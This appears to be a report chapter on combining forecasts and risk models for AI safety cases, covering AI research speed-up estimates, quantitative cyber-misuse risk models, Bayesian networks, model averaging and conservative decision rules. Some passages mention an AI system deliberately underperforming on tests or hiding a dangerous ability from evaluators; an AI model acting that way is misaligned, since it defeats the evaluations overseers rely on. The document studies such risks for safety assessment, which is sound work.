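In November 2026 METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this had been under 4 percent in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

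Kwa's equation helps explain why the figure was so surprising. If α is 0.35, the top of the range, AI must increase the labour on each remaining task about 4.6-fold to raise research output 1.7-fold, which means automating 78 percent of research tasks. If α is 0.2, the share is 93 percent. In January, Kwa had put the share of tasks automated at 25 to 50 percent. A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress is a much stronger claim than a 1.7-fold increase in employees' productivity.

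The speed-up was also about five months ahead of the original scenario, although the August comparison had put overall progress behind schedule. When the forecasters used a model to reproduce AI 2027's trend, the speed-up reached 1.7 around April 2027, according to the Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026).

The forecasters left the model and its parameter ranges unchanged and used rejection sampling to keep only the simulations that matched the estimate. They also made several simpler forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

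| Method | Central date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of measured capability continues | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's reported levels of research automation keep rising | Late 2027 |
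| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Another estimate, from a toy model by Tom Davidson, put the date in 2027 if AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more computing power.

The choice of method greatly affects a safety case. A claim made on 10 November for the next six months would run until May 2027. In the filtered model, a superhuman AI researcher is more likely than not to arrive within those six months, but every dated extrapolation in the table puts the central date later.

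Part of the gap comes from further automation, which the full model includes and the extrapolations mostly leave out. The rest comes from other changes the filter made to the simulations. In a typical run that passed the filter, AI systems had matched the median human researcher's taste by September 2026. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste usually started lower.

A developer could check that implication. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But the weak results on METR's open-ended tasks suggest that the filtered runs may be too optimistic about research without checkable answers.

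The forecasters then added a second condition, that the AI-driven speed-up had been 1.2 in May, which made the forecast later. A run can reach 1.7 in November by climbing steadily or by rising sharply from almost nothing, and the two kinds of run have very different futures. If the excess over 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, it doubles about every 3.3 months. If it starts at 0.1, it doubles about every 2.1 months. The November condition alone did little to constrain the growth rate, and a typical run that met it was growing faster than the May figure suggests.

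### From the model runs to an overall forecast

In the November update, all six authors concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if companies did not deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the six, had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The November update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

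The forecasters reached these forecasts by judgement, comparing the different methods and drawing on other evidence. METR's report influenced them most. They did not simply adopt February 2027, and their conclusion fits most of the extrapolations better than the filtered median.

Several rows in the table are not independent, though. The straight-line forecast of research taste is a simplified version of the full model, and the filtered runs helped show which parameter values were plausible for it. The forecasts from labour uplift and automation levels both rely on reports by Anthropic and its staff about their own work. Counting the methods that point to 2027 would therefore exaggerate the support for that year, as adding near-duplicate models does in Bayesian model averaging.

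Other forecasters who accepted the direction of the change disagreed about its size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He warned that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility, and thought many of them should have revised their forecasts months before METR's report.

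### What filtering cannot add

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the weighted curves of April 2025 will look better than the larger model that replaced them. The curves had kept an early date likely, whereas the new model gave only a 9 percent chance of a superhuman coder before the old horizon method's median. But the curves' date was early partly because of a bug and because they left out diminishing returns. The forecast would therefore have been right partly by accident, and a developer could not count on such errors to cancel out again.

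The larger model had better-founded mechanisms and could use more kinds of evidence. A bare growth curve has no variable for how much of the progress is due to AI, so METR's estimate could not have updated it directly. The simulator had such a variable, but the estimate fell in the far tail of its distribution for that variable. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the parameter values and the structure of the model, but reached no strong conclusion. A filter can correct the parameter values but not the structure, because it selects among the futures that the simulator can produce, and all of them share the simulator's omissions.

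One possible omission is extra computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. On one published model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would alone make progress 1.24 times as fast. If that had happened at Anthropic, AI would account for only about a 1.5-fold speed-up within METR's total of 1.9. The AI Futures Model takes computing power from a fixed projection, which Halstead said in August nobody had updated since December. If compute had doubled in this way, a filter set to 1.7 would have kept runs with too much automation, because no run included the extra experiments.

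Evidence about an early stage can also change the forecast for a later stage that it doesn't test. In the December model, 17 percent of all simulations had a takeoff at least as aggressive as in AI 2027, judged by how quickly improvements in research taste alone would speed up further progress. Among the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35 percent. Part of the increase came from a correlation the forecasters had specified between progress in coding and progress in research taste. Kokotajlo doubted that early arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely, since a later takeoff would have far more computing power available. If he is right, keeping only the simulations with fast progress now makes the takeoff forecast too aggressive.

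Tadepalli makes a related objection to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. That step might require collecting data outside AI research, which could be slow however good the researcher is. METR's estimate contains no evidence about it. Lifland had noted that the model omits data shortages, so filtering would still give a long delay from that cause zero probability, however many simulations the forecasters ran.

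The remedy is to add the missing mechanism to the model, or to keep a rival model that contains it and give that rival a weight. Keeping a rival also means that a low pass rate can reduce the full model's weight. Suppose a forecaster had put 80 percent on the full model and 20 percent on a cruder one. If the full model gave a 1.7-fold speed-up by November a 4 percent chance and the cruder model gave it 20 percent, observing that speed-up would change the weights to 44 percent for the full model and 56 percent for the cruder one. Filtering the full model alone hides this loss of credibility, because the probabilities of the few runs that pass are rescaled to total 100 percent.

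## Combining models of dangerous capabilities and the harm they cause

The AI Futures Project forecasts abilities, such as coding without human help. A safety case also has to connect these abilities to the harm they could cause, which a test score doesn't measure. A system that thousands of people use against poorly defended targets can do more damage than a more capable one that passes every hacking test but that criminals can't access. A model of misuse also has to include who attacks, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does.

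Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply these factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to cyberattacks. One of their scenarios involves ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. For skilled groups working without AI's help to attack small and medium-sized businesses, they estimated 10 groups, 200 attacks per group per year, a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, or about $102 million of damage a year. As a check, they extended the groups' implied income to all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis had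 reported $813 million in ransoms for 2024.

AI could double this harm by letting each group attack twice as often, even if no single attack became more likely to succeed. A hacking test wouldn't directly measure this increase in attacks.

### From test scores to a distribution of harm

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The lists in the methods paper allow 560 combinations, and the cyber study modelled nine.
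2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and break the chance of success into stages. The cyber study took its stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose a test that is relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given test result.
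6. Combine the answers by simulation.

To check whether expert review would catch mistakes, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three.

The fifth step links capability to risk. The researchers arrange a test's tasks in order of difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts to assume it is the hardest task the AI system can reliably solve and to estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group using the system would get into a company's network. Experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and then answer again. Each answer consists of a best guess, a range from the lowest to the highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies within that range.

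This takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts.

In the sixth step, the researchers fit a Beta distribution to each probability. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1 and can skew in either direction, so it can represent the view of an expert who thinks 20 percent is most likely but wouldn't rule out 70 percent. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use the PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution stretched to run from the lowest possible value, a, to the highest, b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where m is the most likely value.

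A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's curves and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. The result is a linear pool of the experts' complete models with equal weights.

The resulting spread describes uncertainty about *average* annual harm. It does not show how much harm varies from year to year, so a developer can't use it to estimate the chance of an exceptionally bad year. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately, because their method probably underestimates risk when rare disasters account for much of the harm.

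### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised expected harm above the level without AI, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. Expected harm was higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. The best systems at the time solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. At METR's recent rates, time horizons have doubled three or four times since then, so the hypothetical system may be a better guide to AI in December 2026 than the late 2025 systems are.

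The increases came mainly from AI raising the number of attackers in some scenarios, and from it raising the chance of success or the damage in others.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimates implied that AI *reduced* harm. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead attackers or get in their way, but the fall was partly an artefact. The experts often narrowed lopsided ranges, which can lower the PERT mean even when the best guess stays the same. For example, if the most likely damage is $1 million and the range is $0 to $10 million, the PERT mean is $2.3 million. Narrowing the range to $0.5 million to $2 million lowers the mean to $1.1 million.

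The simulated experts also gave much lower totals than the human experts did. On the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the increase in total risk estimated by the human experts was in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts sometimes even assigned less risk to a more capable system, which makes little sense when that system can do everything the weaker one can.

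Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. That caution is warranted, since a developer could cut the reported risk by a factor of ten by replacing human experts with simulated ones. The human estimates aren't a reliable benchmark either, because a minority of very high values pulled their average above the middle half of the distribution.

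### One ability behind several stages

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage of an attack gives the correct overall probability only if each one assumes the earlier stages succeeded. Suppose an attack has three stages, and testers think an AI system is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled at hacking. A skilled system has a 90 percent chance of success at each stage, and an unskilled one has a 10 percent chance, regardless of what happened at earlier stages. The average chance at each stage is 50 percent, and multiplying the three averages gives a 12.5 percent chance that the whole attack succeeds. The correct figure is 36.5 percent, because a system that succeeds at the first stage is more likely to be skilled and so more likely to succeed at the next two.

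| What the attacker needs | Chance if the stages were independent | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Success at all three stages | 12.5 percent | 36.5 percent |
| Success at any one of the three | 87.5 percent | 63.5 percent |

In the top row, assuming independence understates the risk almost threefold. A skilled system completes the whole attack 72.9 percent of the time and an unskilled one almost never does, so the average is 36.5 percent. In the bottom row, the three stages are alternative ways in, and assuming independence overstates the risk because an unskilled system is likely to fail at all of them.

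Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking for the chance of each stage *given* success at the one before. In the example, the correct answers are 50, 82 and 89 percent, which multiply to 36.5 percent. But to give those answers, an expert has to realise that success at the first stage raises the probability of a skilled system from 50 to 90 percent. Someone who considers each stage separately will probably answer 50 percent for all three.

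Test results also help because they give information about the shared ability. If a test before the attack raised the probability that the system is skilled to 90 percent, the overall chance of success at each stage would be 82 percent. Assuming the stages are independent would then give a 55 percent chance that the whole attack succeeds, but the actual chance would be 66 percent.

Each simulation run uses only one expert's estimates, which also affects the result. If one expert gives each of three stages a 20 percent probability and another gives each 80 percent, the average of their complete forecasts is 26 percent. Drawing each stage's estimate from a randomly chosen expert would give 12.5 percent.

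Analysts could estimate all 45 correlations among ten parameters, but it's usually easier to add one variable for the underlying skill and specify how strongly each parameter depends on it.

The cyber models still treat the number of attackers and their success rate as independent, though success probably attracts more attackers. Suppose there are equal odds of 5 groups with a 3 percent success rate and 15 groups with a 9 percent rate, and each group makes 200 attacks a year. Multiplying the averages gives 120 successful attacks a year, but the true average is 150.

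A flaw in the testing could matter more. If testers fail to bring out a system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on the test will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other parameter once analysts include it in their models.

### A network for a risk threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network for deciding whether AI has pushed cyber risk past an intolerable level. The scenario models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones that calculate the chance that an attack succeeds. The proposed network would include defences and wider changes in how criminals operate, and the states of its final variable might be low, medium, high and intolerable.

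Their sample threshold concerns AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, or changing the threat landscape abruptly. They illustrate part of it with a phishing network whose final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Other variables include how well AI writes and personalises messages, how much of the attackers' work it automates, and the defenders' email filtering.

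An invented example shows how evidence updates such a network. Suppose the chance that an employee opens the email is 40 percent if the AI writes at expert level and the filter is weak, 10 percent if only one of these is true, and 2 percent if neither is. Before any testing, the analyst gives expert-level writing a probability of 50 percent and a weak filter 20 percent. The chance that the employee opens the email is then 9.8 percent. If a test shows that the AI writes at expert level, that chance rises to 16 percent.

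The analyst can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If they had no test result but learned that an employee had opened the email, the probability of a weak filter would rise from 20 to 51 percent.

An analyst can combine expert opinion and data within a single variable. Jackson and colleagues describe one method, which treats an expert's guess as a number of imaginary cases. Suppose an expert guesses that 20 percent of people will click on a link, and the analyst counts that guess as 50 cases. A trial in which 54 of 100 people click would then raise the estimate to 43 percent. Counting the guess as 500 cases would raise it only to 26 percent, so the analyst needs to justify the number chosen.

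AI can help both attackers and defenders, and a test of attacking ability alone would miss the benefit to defenders. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which AI-automated phishing achieved a 54 percent click rate, matching human experts and far exceeding the 12 percent for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25 percent of phishing messages without any false alarms.

The proposal is still far from a working threshold. The paper's network is an illustration, and no standard method exists for turning test results into its probabilities. Adding variables also brings back the problems of fast-growing tables and intractable calculations. Standard Bayesian networks have no feedback loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other. Analysts can work around this by giving each variable a separate copy for every month, but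 that requires many more probabilities. Even a perfect network wouldn't determine how much risk society should tolerate.

### Several models and the weather analogy

A 22-expert workshop, reported by Jackson and colleagues in September 2026, favoured keeping several models over putting everything into one network, partly because different decisions need different models. A model for judging whether risk has passed a threshold should be most accurate near that threshold, while one for choosing safeguards should represent the causes of harm well. The report also suggests running models with different assumptions side by side and combining them, for example by Bayesian model averaging.

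Averaging makes sense for rival models of the same harm. If two models estimate annual ransomware damage at $100 million and $1 billion, weighting them equally gives $550 million. If the two figures are instead for ransomware and espionage, the total is $1.1 billion, because both can happen. Adding can still count damage twice if the scenarios overlap. For example, one scenario in the cyber study covers criminals who steal and sell passwords, including the damage from ransomware attacks by the buyers. Adding a separate ransomware scenario could count some of that damage again.

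The workshop report supports averaging by citing weather forecasting, where it has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unadjusted forecasts. But weather forecasters learn how much weight to give each model from a constant supply of outcomes. Suppose one model always gives a 30 percent chance of rain, another always gives 40 percent, and it rains on 30 percent of days. If each day is independent, it takes about 140 days on average for the evidence to favour the better model by 20 to 1.

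Suppose two models put the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe at 1 percent and 10 percent a year. A year without one favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1, so reaching 20 to 1 would take more than 31 such years. A single catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by 10 to 1, but by then the harm would have happened. AI systems and defences would also change completely in three decades, so the early years would be weak evidence about current risk. The weights on the two models would therefore come almost entirely from the forecasters' priors.

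The analogy works better for parts of a model that cover frequent outcomes. Phishing trials measure click rates, and experiments can compare how well novices complete a hacking task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before such experiments so the results can count against their models. Analysts could use a record of these predictions and results to weight rival models of one stage, but it would be weaker evidence about the size of a catastrophe. Comparisons with past crime will also get harder as criminals adopt AI, because fewer attacks made without AI will be available as a baseline.

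For catastrophic harm, then, showing the rival estimates side by side is more informative than an average with weights that nobody can check.

### Agreement on which safeguard helps most

Models that give different estimates of the size of a risk can still help a developer choose between safeguards. The workshop report argues that whether the models rank safeguards in the same order may matter more for decisions than how accurately they estimate damage.

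Such agreement is easy to explain when harm is simply the number of attackers multiplied by their chance of getting in and the damage per attack. Suppose one model estimates annual damage at $100 million and another at $2 billion because they use different numbers of attackers. Better login security halves the chance of getting in, and better backups cut the damage per attack by 30 percent. Login security prevents more harm in both models, saving $50 million against $30 million in the first and $1 billion against $600 million in the second. The order stays the same because the number of attackers multiplies both savings equally.

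The order of the safeguards can change if the models disagree about how attacks work. Suppose the second model has two independent ways into the network, each with a 60 percent chance of success, and login security protects only one. Without login security, attackers get in 84 percent of the time. If it halves the chance of success on the route it protects, they get in 72 percent of the time. That prevents only about 14 percent of the harm, so backups become the better choice. The order can also change if attackers respond to a safeguard by switching methods, or if each safeguard works against a different kind of attack and the models disagree about which kind does more damage.

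Developers should therefore compare how safeguards perform in risk models with different structures, not just different parameter values. In the cyber study, the stage at which AI helped attackers most varied between scenarios, so a safeguard that works best against ransomware may do little against espionage.

Even if both models rank the same safeguard first, that safeguard may not reduce the harm enough. Halving the harm leaves $50 million a year in the first model and $1 billion in the second. If the developer had set a limit of $200 million, the system would be safe to release according to the first model but not the second.

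## What a combined estimate must show to support a safety claim

A safety claim puts an upper limit on something bad, such as the chance of crossing a threshold or the amount of annual damage. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. Many current methods may instead produce lower bounds, because their scenarios cover only part of the possible harm. Whether a safety claim holds therefore often depends on the most pessimistic credible model.

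### How little weight the accelerating model can have

Suppose the developer in the running example must show that the chance of crossing within six months is at most 10 percent. The plateau and steady models, kept in their starting proportions of 2 to 5, average 7.7 percent. If the accelerating model has weight w, the combined chance in percent is

60w + 7.7(1 − w)

This stays within the limit only if w is at most about 4.4 percent. The developer started with a weight of 30 percent, so new results would have to favour the other two models by more than 9 to 1 to lower it that far. A critic who gives the accelerating model a 5 percent chance can still reject the claim.

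If the limit were 1 percent, no choice of weights would bring the combined estimate within it, because even the plateau model gives 2 percent and an average can't be lower than its lowest component. The developer would need a larger gap between the system's present ability and the threshold, or stronger evidence that growth is about to stop.

### Three decision rules

The developer could require that the average meet the limit, that the worst plausible model meet it, or that every model on the list meet it. The table applies these rules to the running example, counting a model as plausible if its weight is at least 1 percent.

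| Weight of the accelerating model | Average | Worst plausible model | Worst model on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 23.4 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| 4 percent | 9.8 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 8.0 percent | 10 percent | 60 percent |

The average is the only one of these figures that fully accounts for how plausible each model is. If crossing does the same harm in every model, expected harm depends only on the average, and a developer who acts on a more pessimistic figure will sometimes pause when the benefit doesn't justify it. But crossing may do more harm when growth is accelerating, because there is less time to respond. In that case the developer should average the harm across the models, which gives the accelerating model even more influence. The average also depends on weights that come largely from judgement. Weights of 4 and 5 percent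 lead to opposite decisions here, and data from a couple of dozen AI systems aren't enough to tell which is right.

Acting on the worst plausible model requires less precision, because the developer only has to decide whether each model's weight is above the cut-off. The result is an upper limit on the risk if one of the plausible models is correct. However, the reported risk jumps from 10 to 60 percent when the accelerating model's weight rises from 0.9 to 1.1 percent. Splitting a model can also change the result. For example, the accelerating model could be split into a sharp version with a 90 percent chance of crossing and a mild one with a 30 percent chance, each with half the original weight. The average would stay at 23.4 percent, but the worst case would rise from 60 to 90 percent.

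This rule gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the models. A developer can lower the reported risk by leaving out the accelerating model, and a critic can block any system by adding a model in which disaster is nearly certain. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that acting on tiny probabilities would prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster were large enough. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. This reply works for AI risk as a whole, but not for every model that someone might add to a safety case.

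It is reasonable to require that any added model describe a mechanism and assign at least a moderate probability to the results so far. The developer and outside reviewers could agree on the list of models and the minimum probability before the next test, when neither side knows which choice will favour it.

Requiring every model to pass avoids the need for weights and cut-offs. It also works when the models measure different things, such as time horizons and annual damage, provided each has its own limit. If all pass, people who disagree about which model is right can still agree on the decision. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came close to this, since it held under changes to the analysis.

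Near a threshold, though, requiring every model to pass the system penalises developers for using more models. Suppose a developer uses ten models to assess a safe system, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly failing it. The chance that at least one fails it is about 40 percent, compared with 5 percent if the developer had used a single model. Even when all the models agree, they can share an omission, as all the runs of the AI Futures Project's simulator do.

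### Earthquake hazards at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have faced the same choice of rule for decades. To decide how much shaking a plant must withstand, they estimate how often shaking of each strength will occur at the site. Rival ground-motion models predict how strongly an earthquake of a given size will shake a site at a given distance. Analysts put these models on the branches of a logic tree, along with rival assumptions about where earthquakes start and how large they can be. They give each branch a weight and multiply the weights along a path to get the weight of that combination of assumptions. The result is a distribution of estimates for the site.

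In 2005, experts disagreed about which part of that distribution engineers should use. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued for percentiles, which let a regulator choose an explicit level of confidence. They objected that a few extreme branches can dominate the mean, especially for rare, strong shaking. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that a decision-maker who needs a single figure should always prefer the mean. They argued that this choice fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents set by safety goals and cost-benefit analysis.

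Suppose dangerous shaking occurs once in 100,000 years in branches with 90 percent of the weight, and once in 1,000 years in the rest. The mean frequency is about once in 9,200 years, and nearly all of it comes from the pessimistic branches. The 85th percentile is still once in 100,000 years, so a percentile that seems cautious can be completely unaffected by a pessimistic model. In the running example, the median is 10 percent, so a developer who used it could meet the limit without lowering the accelerating model's weight.

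Percentiles also depend on how the analyst classifies uncertainty. The analyst can treat the locations of unknown faults as random within one model, or give each possible arrangement its own branch. Spreading the uncertainty across branches moves the percentiles apart but leaves the mean about the same. The worst-case rule has the same weakness when someone splits the accelerating model. This is a good reason to prefer the mean to a percentile, although it doesn't make the weights behind the mean more reliable.

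Logic trees have not solved that problem. Like Bayesian model averaging, a logic tree needs exactly one option at each fork to be right, and Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) questioned whether real trees meet this requirement. In *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) point out that no objective test has ever validated PSHA, although regulators have relied on it for almost 50 years, including for nuclear safety criteria. They add that its assumptions conflict with what is now known about earthquakes. The precedent shows that regulators can make decisions with weighted rival models, but not that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

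### A bound over plausible theories

The worst-case rule needs a principled cut-off for plausibility. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive one for a guardrail that blocks an AI system's dangerous actions. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote might go against that member, but the highest probability of harm that any member gives is always at least as high as the true probability.

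Some theories are more plausible than others, so the method ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The method then sets the upper bound on the probability of harm to the highest probability under any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the bound holds at every point in time with probability at least 1 − δ.

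For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05. The developer in the running example doesn't know which model is true, so the safe choice is the smallest starting weight, 0.2, which means α must be below 0.01. The accelerating model then stays in the bound until its weight falls below 1 percent, which would take evidence of about 42 to 1 against it, whereas the average needed only about 9 to 1. Longer lists of models make the bound more conservative, because a true model with a starting weight of 0.001 would require an α below 0.00005.

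Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data from a process that doesn't change. Once there is enough data, it is safe to use the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. With little data, this can be less cautious than averaging. If the accelerating model had a weight of 10 percent, its product would be 0.060 and the steady model's about 0.064. The rule would select the steady model, whose probability of harm is 10 percent, although the average would be about 13 percent. AI progress changes over time and provides little data, so a developer has little reason to rely on this version.

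The researchers tested such guardrails in a simple game. An agent chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. A guardrail based on the average forecast prevented every explosion when its limit was strict, but allowed many when the limit was looser. With α close to 0, the worst-case guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With moderate values of α, it did about as well as the guardrail based on the average forecast. With high values, its risk estimate was usually too low for actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion.

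Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions at a limit of 10 percent per step, because an episode could last 25 steps. If every step carried a 10 percent risk, the chance of an explosion during a 25-step episode would be 93 percent. Risk accumulates in the same way when a developer renews a six-month safety claim. A 10 percent chance of crossing in each period becomes 65 percent over five years, so the limit for one period should reflect how many periods the developer expects to cover.

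The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior weight above zero. Bengio and colleagues consider limiting excessive caution an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still label harmless actions dangerous. The opposite problem arises when a reassuring theory and a worrying one have made identical predictions so far. For example, a theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when the system's records show harm agree until the recording fails, so earlier data can't favour either. The worst-case rule has the advantage here because it keeps both theories if α is small enough.

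### The chance that the argument is flawed

Each of these rules takes the models' forecasts at face value, but the safety argument itself may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the harm and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of harm X given that the report's argument A is sound. Suppose the chance of harm is one in a million if the argument is sound and one in a hundred if it isn't, and one such argument in a thousand is flawed. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, of which 10 in a million, or 91 percent, comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If better modelling cut the risk under a sound argument to one in a billion, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million. Beyond a certain point, the developer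 gains more by having someone check the argument than by refining the forecast.

Assuming that only one argument in a thousand is flawed may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. To estimate the rate more closely, they divide an argument's possible failures into those of theory, model and calculation. In an AI forecast, the theory might be that the time horizon tracks dangerous ability, the model might be a growth curve, and the calculation is the code. The bug in the AI 2027 forecast was a calculation error. As an example of a model error, Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the contribution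 of one form of lithium.

Their main cases are particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis used around 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. After the accelerator had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though observers can only exist on planets that have survived. The corrected estimate was lower still. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small is almost no guide to the actual risk, because a mistake in the argument is so much more likely.

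Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument might lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it, but they note that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. The correction is modest in the running example because the estimated risk is already high. The formula matters far more for claims about catastrophes, where developers want to report very small risks.

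The hardest term to estimate is the chance of harm if the argument fails. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the premise that an expert can rarely be certain of a safety claim. If the developer knows nothing about what happens when the claim is false, the only fully conservative assumption is that harm is certain. A developer who is 99 percent confident that the risk is at most one in a million can then claim only that it is at most about 1 percent. To claim a lower risk, the developer needs a separate reason to think the system would probably be harmless even if the main argument were wrong.

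### Two arguments with a shared assumption

A second argument can provide that reason. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would decay, that if they were stable they would probably keep an electric charge and so be easier to stop, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the others fail.

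How much a second argument adds depends on what could make both fail. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, study a safety system that should fail less than once in a thousand uses. One argument relies on testing, and the other on a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. Testers need an "oracle", a way to tell whether each output is correct. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too, because the same misunderstanding can affect both.

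Suppose each of two arguments has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures were independent, both would fail only 1 percent of the time. Now suppose both rely on an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and that their other weaknesses are independent. Both then fail about 5.3 percent of the time, so the second argument roughly halves the doubt instead of cutting it tenfold. A third argument with the same assumption could not bring the doubt below 5 percent. In one of Littlewood and Wright's more plausible examples, adding a proof cut the doubt to a third of its original level.

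In AI safety cases, it is easy to mistake related forecasts for independent ones. If experts formed their opinions from the same test results used in a time-horizon forecast, a flaw in those tests would distort both the experts' forecast and the time-horizon forecast.

Littlewood and Wright also found that a second argument can reduce confidence even when its evidence is entirely favourable, though they take no position on whether this happens with real experts. In an invented AI example, a developer is 90 percent confident after a first round of tests that a system lacks a dangerous ability, and assigns the other 10 percent to the possibility that the system is hiding it. In a second round, the system fails every task. A system that lacks the ability would do that only 30 percent of the time, because it would usually solve a few easy tasks, while a system hiding the ability would do it 90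 percent of the time. The developer's confidence should fall to 75 percent, because a perfect result can be a sign that the test isn't working.

### Residual doubt in Assurance 2.0

In Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building and checking safety cases, reviewers search for "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong. The developer must then refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept what remains as a residual doubt and show that it poses negligible risk.

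Barrett and colleagues applied the method to part of a cyber safety case. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depended on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within the next five, and shutting the system down within one more. The researchers had difficulty with the residual doubt about detection, because showing that the risk was negligible would have meant estimating the harm from a kind of attack that nobody had yet imagined. They suggested adding a category of contextual doubt for outside events that the developer can't control.

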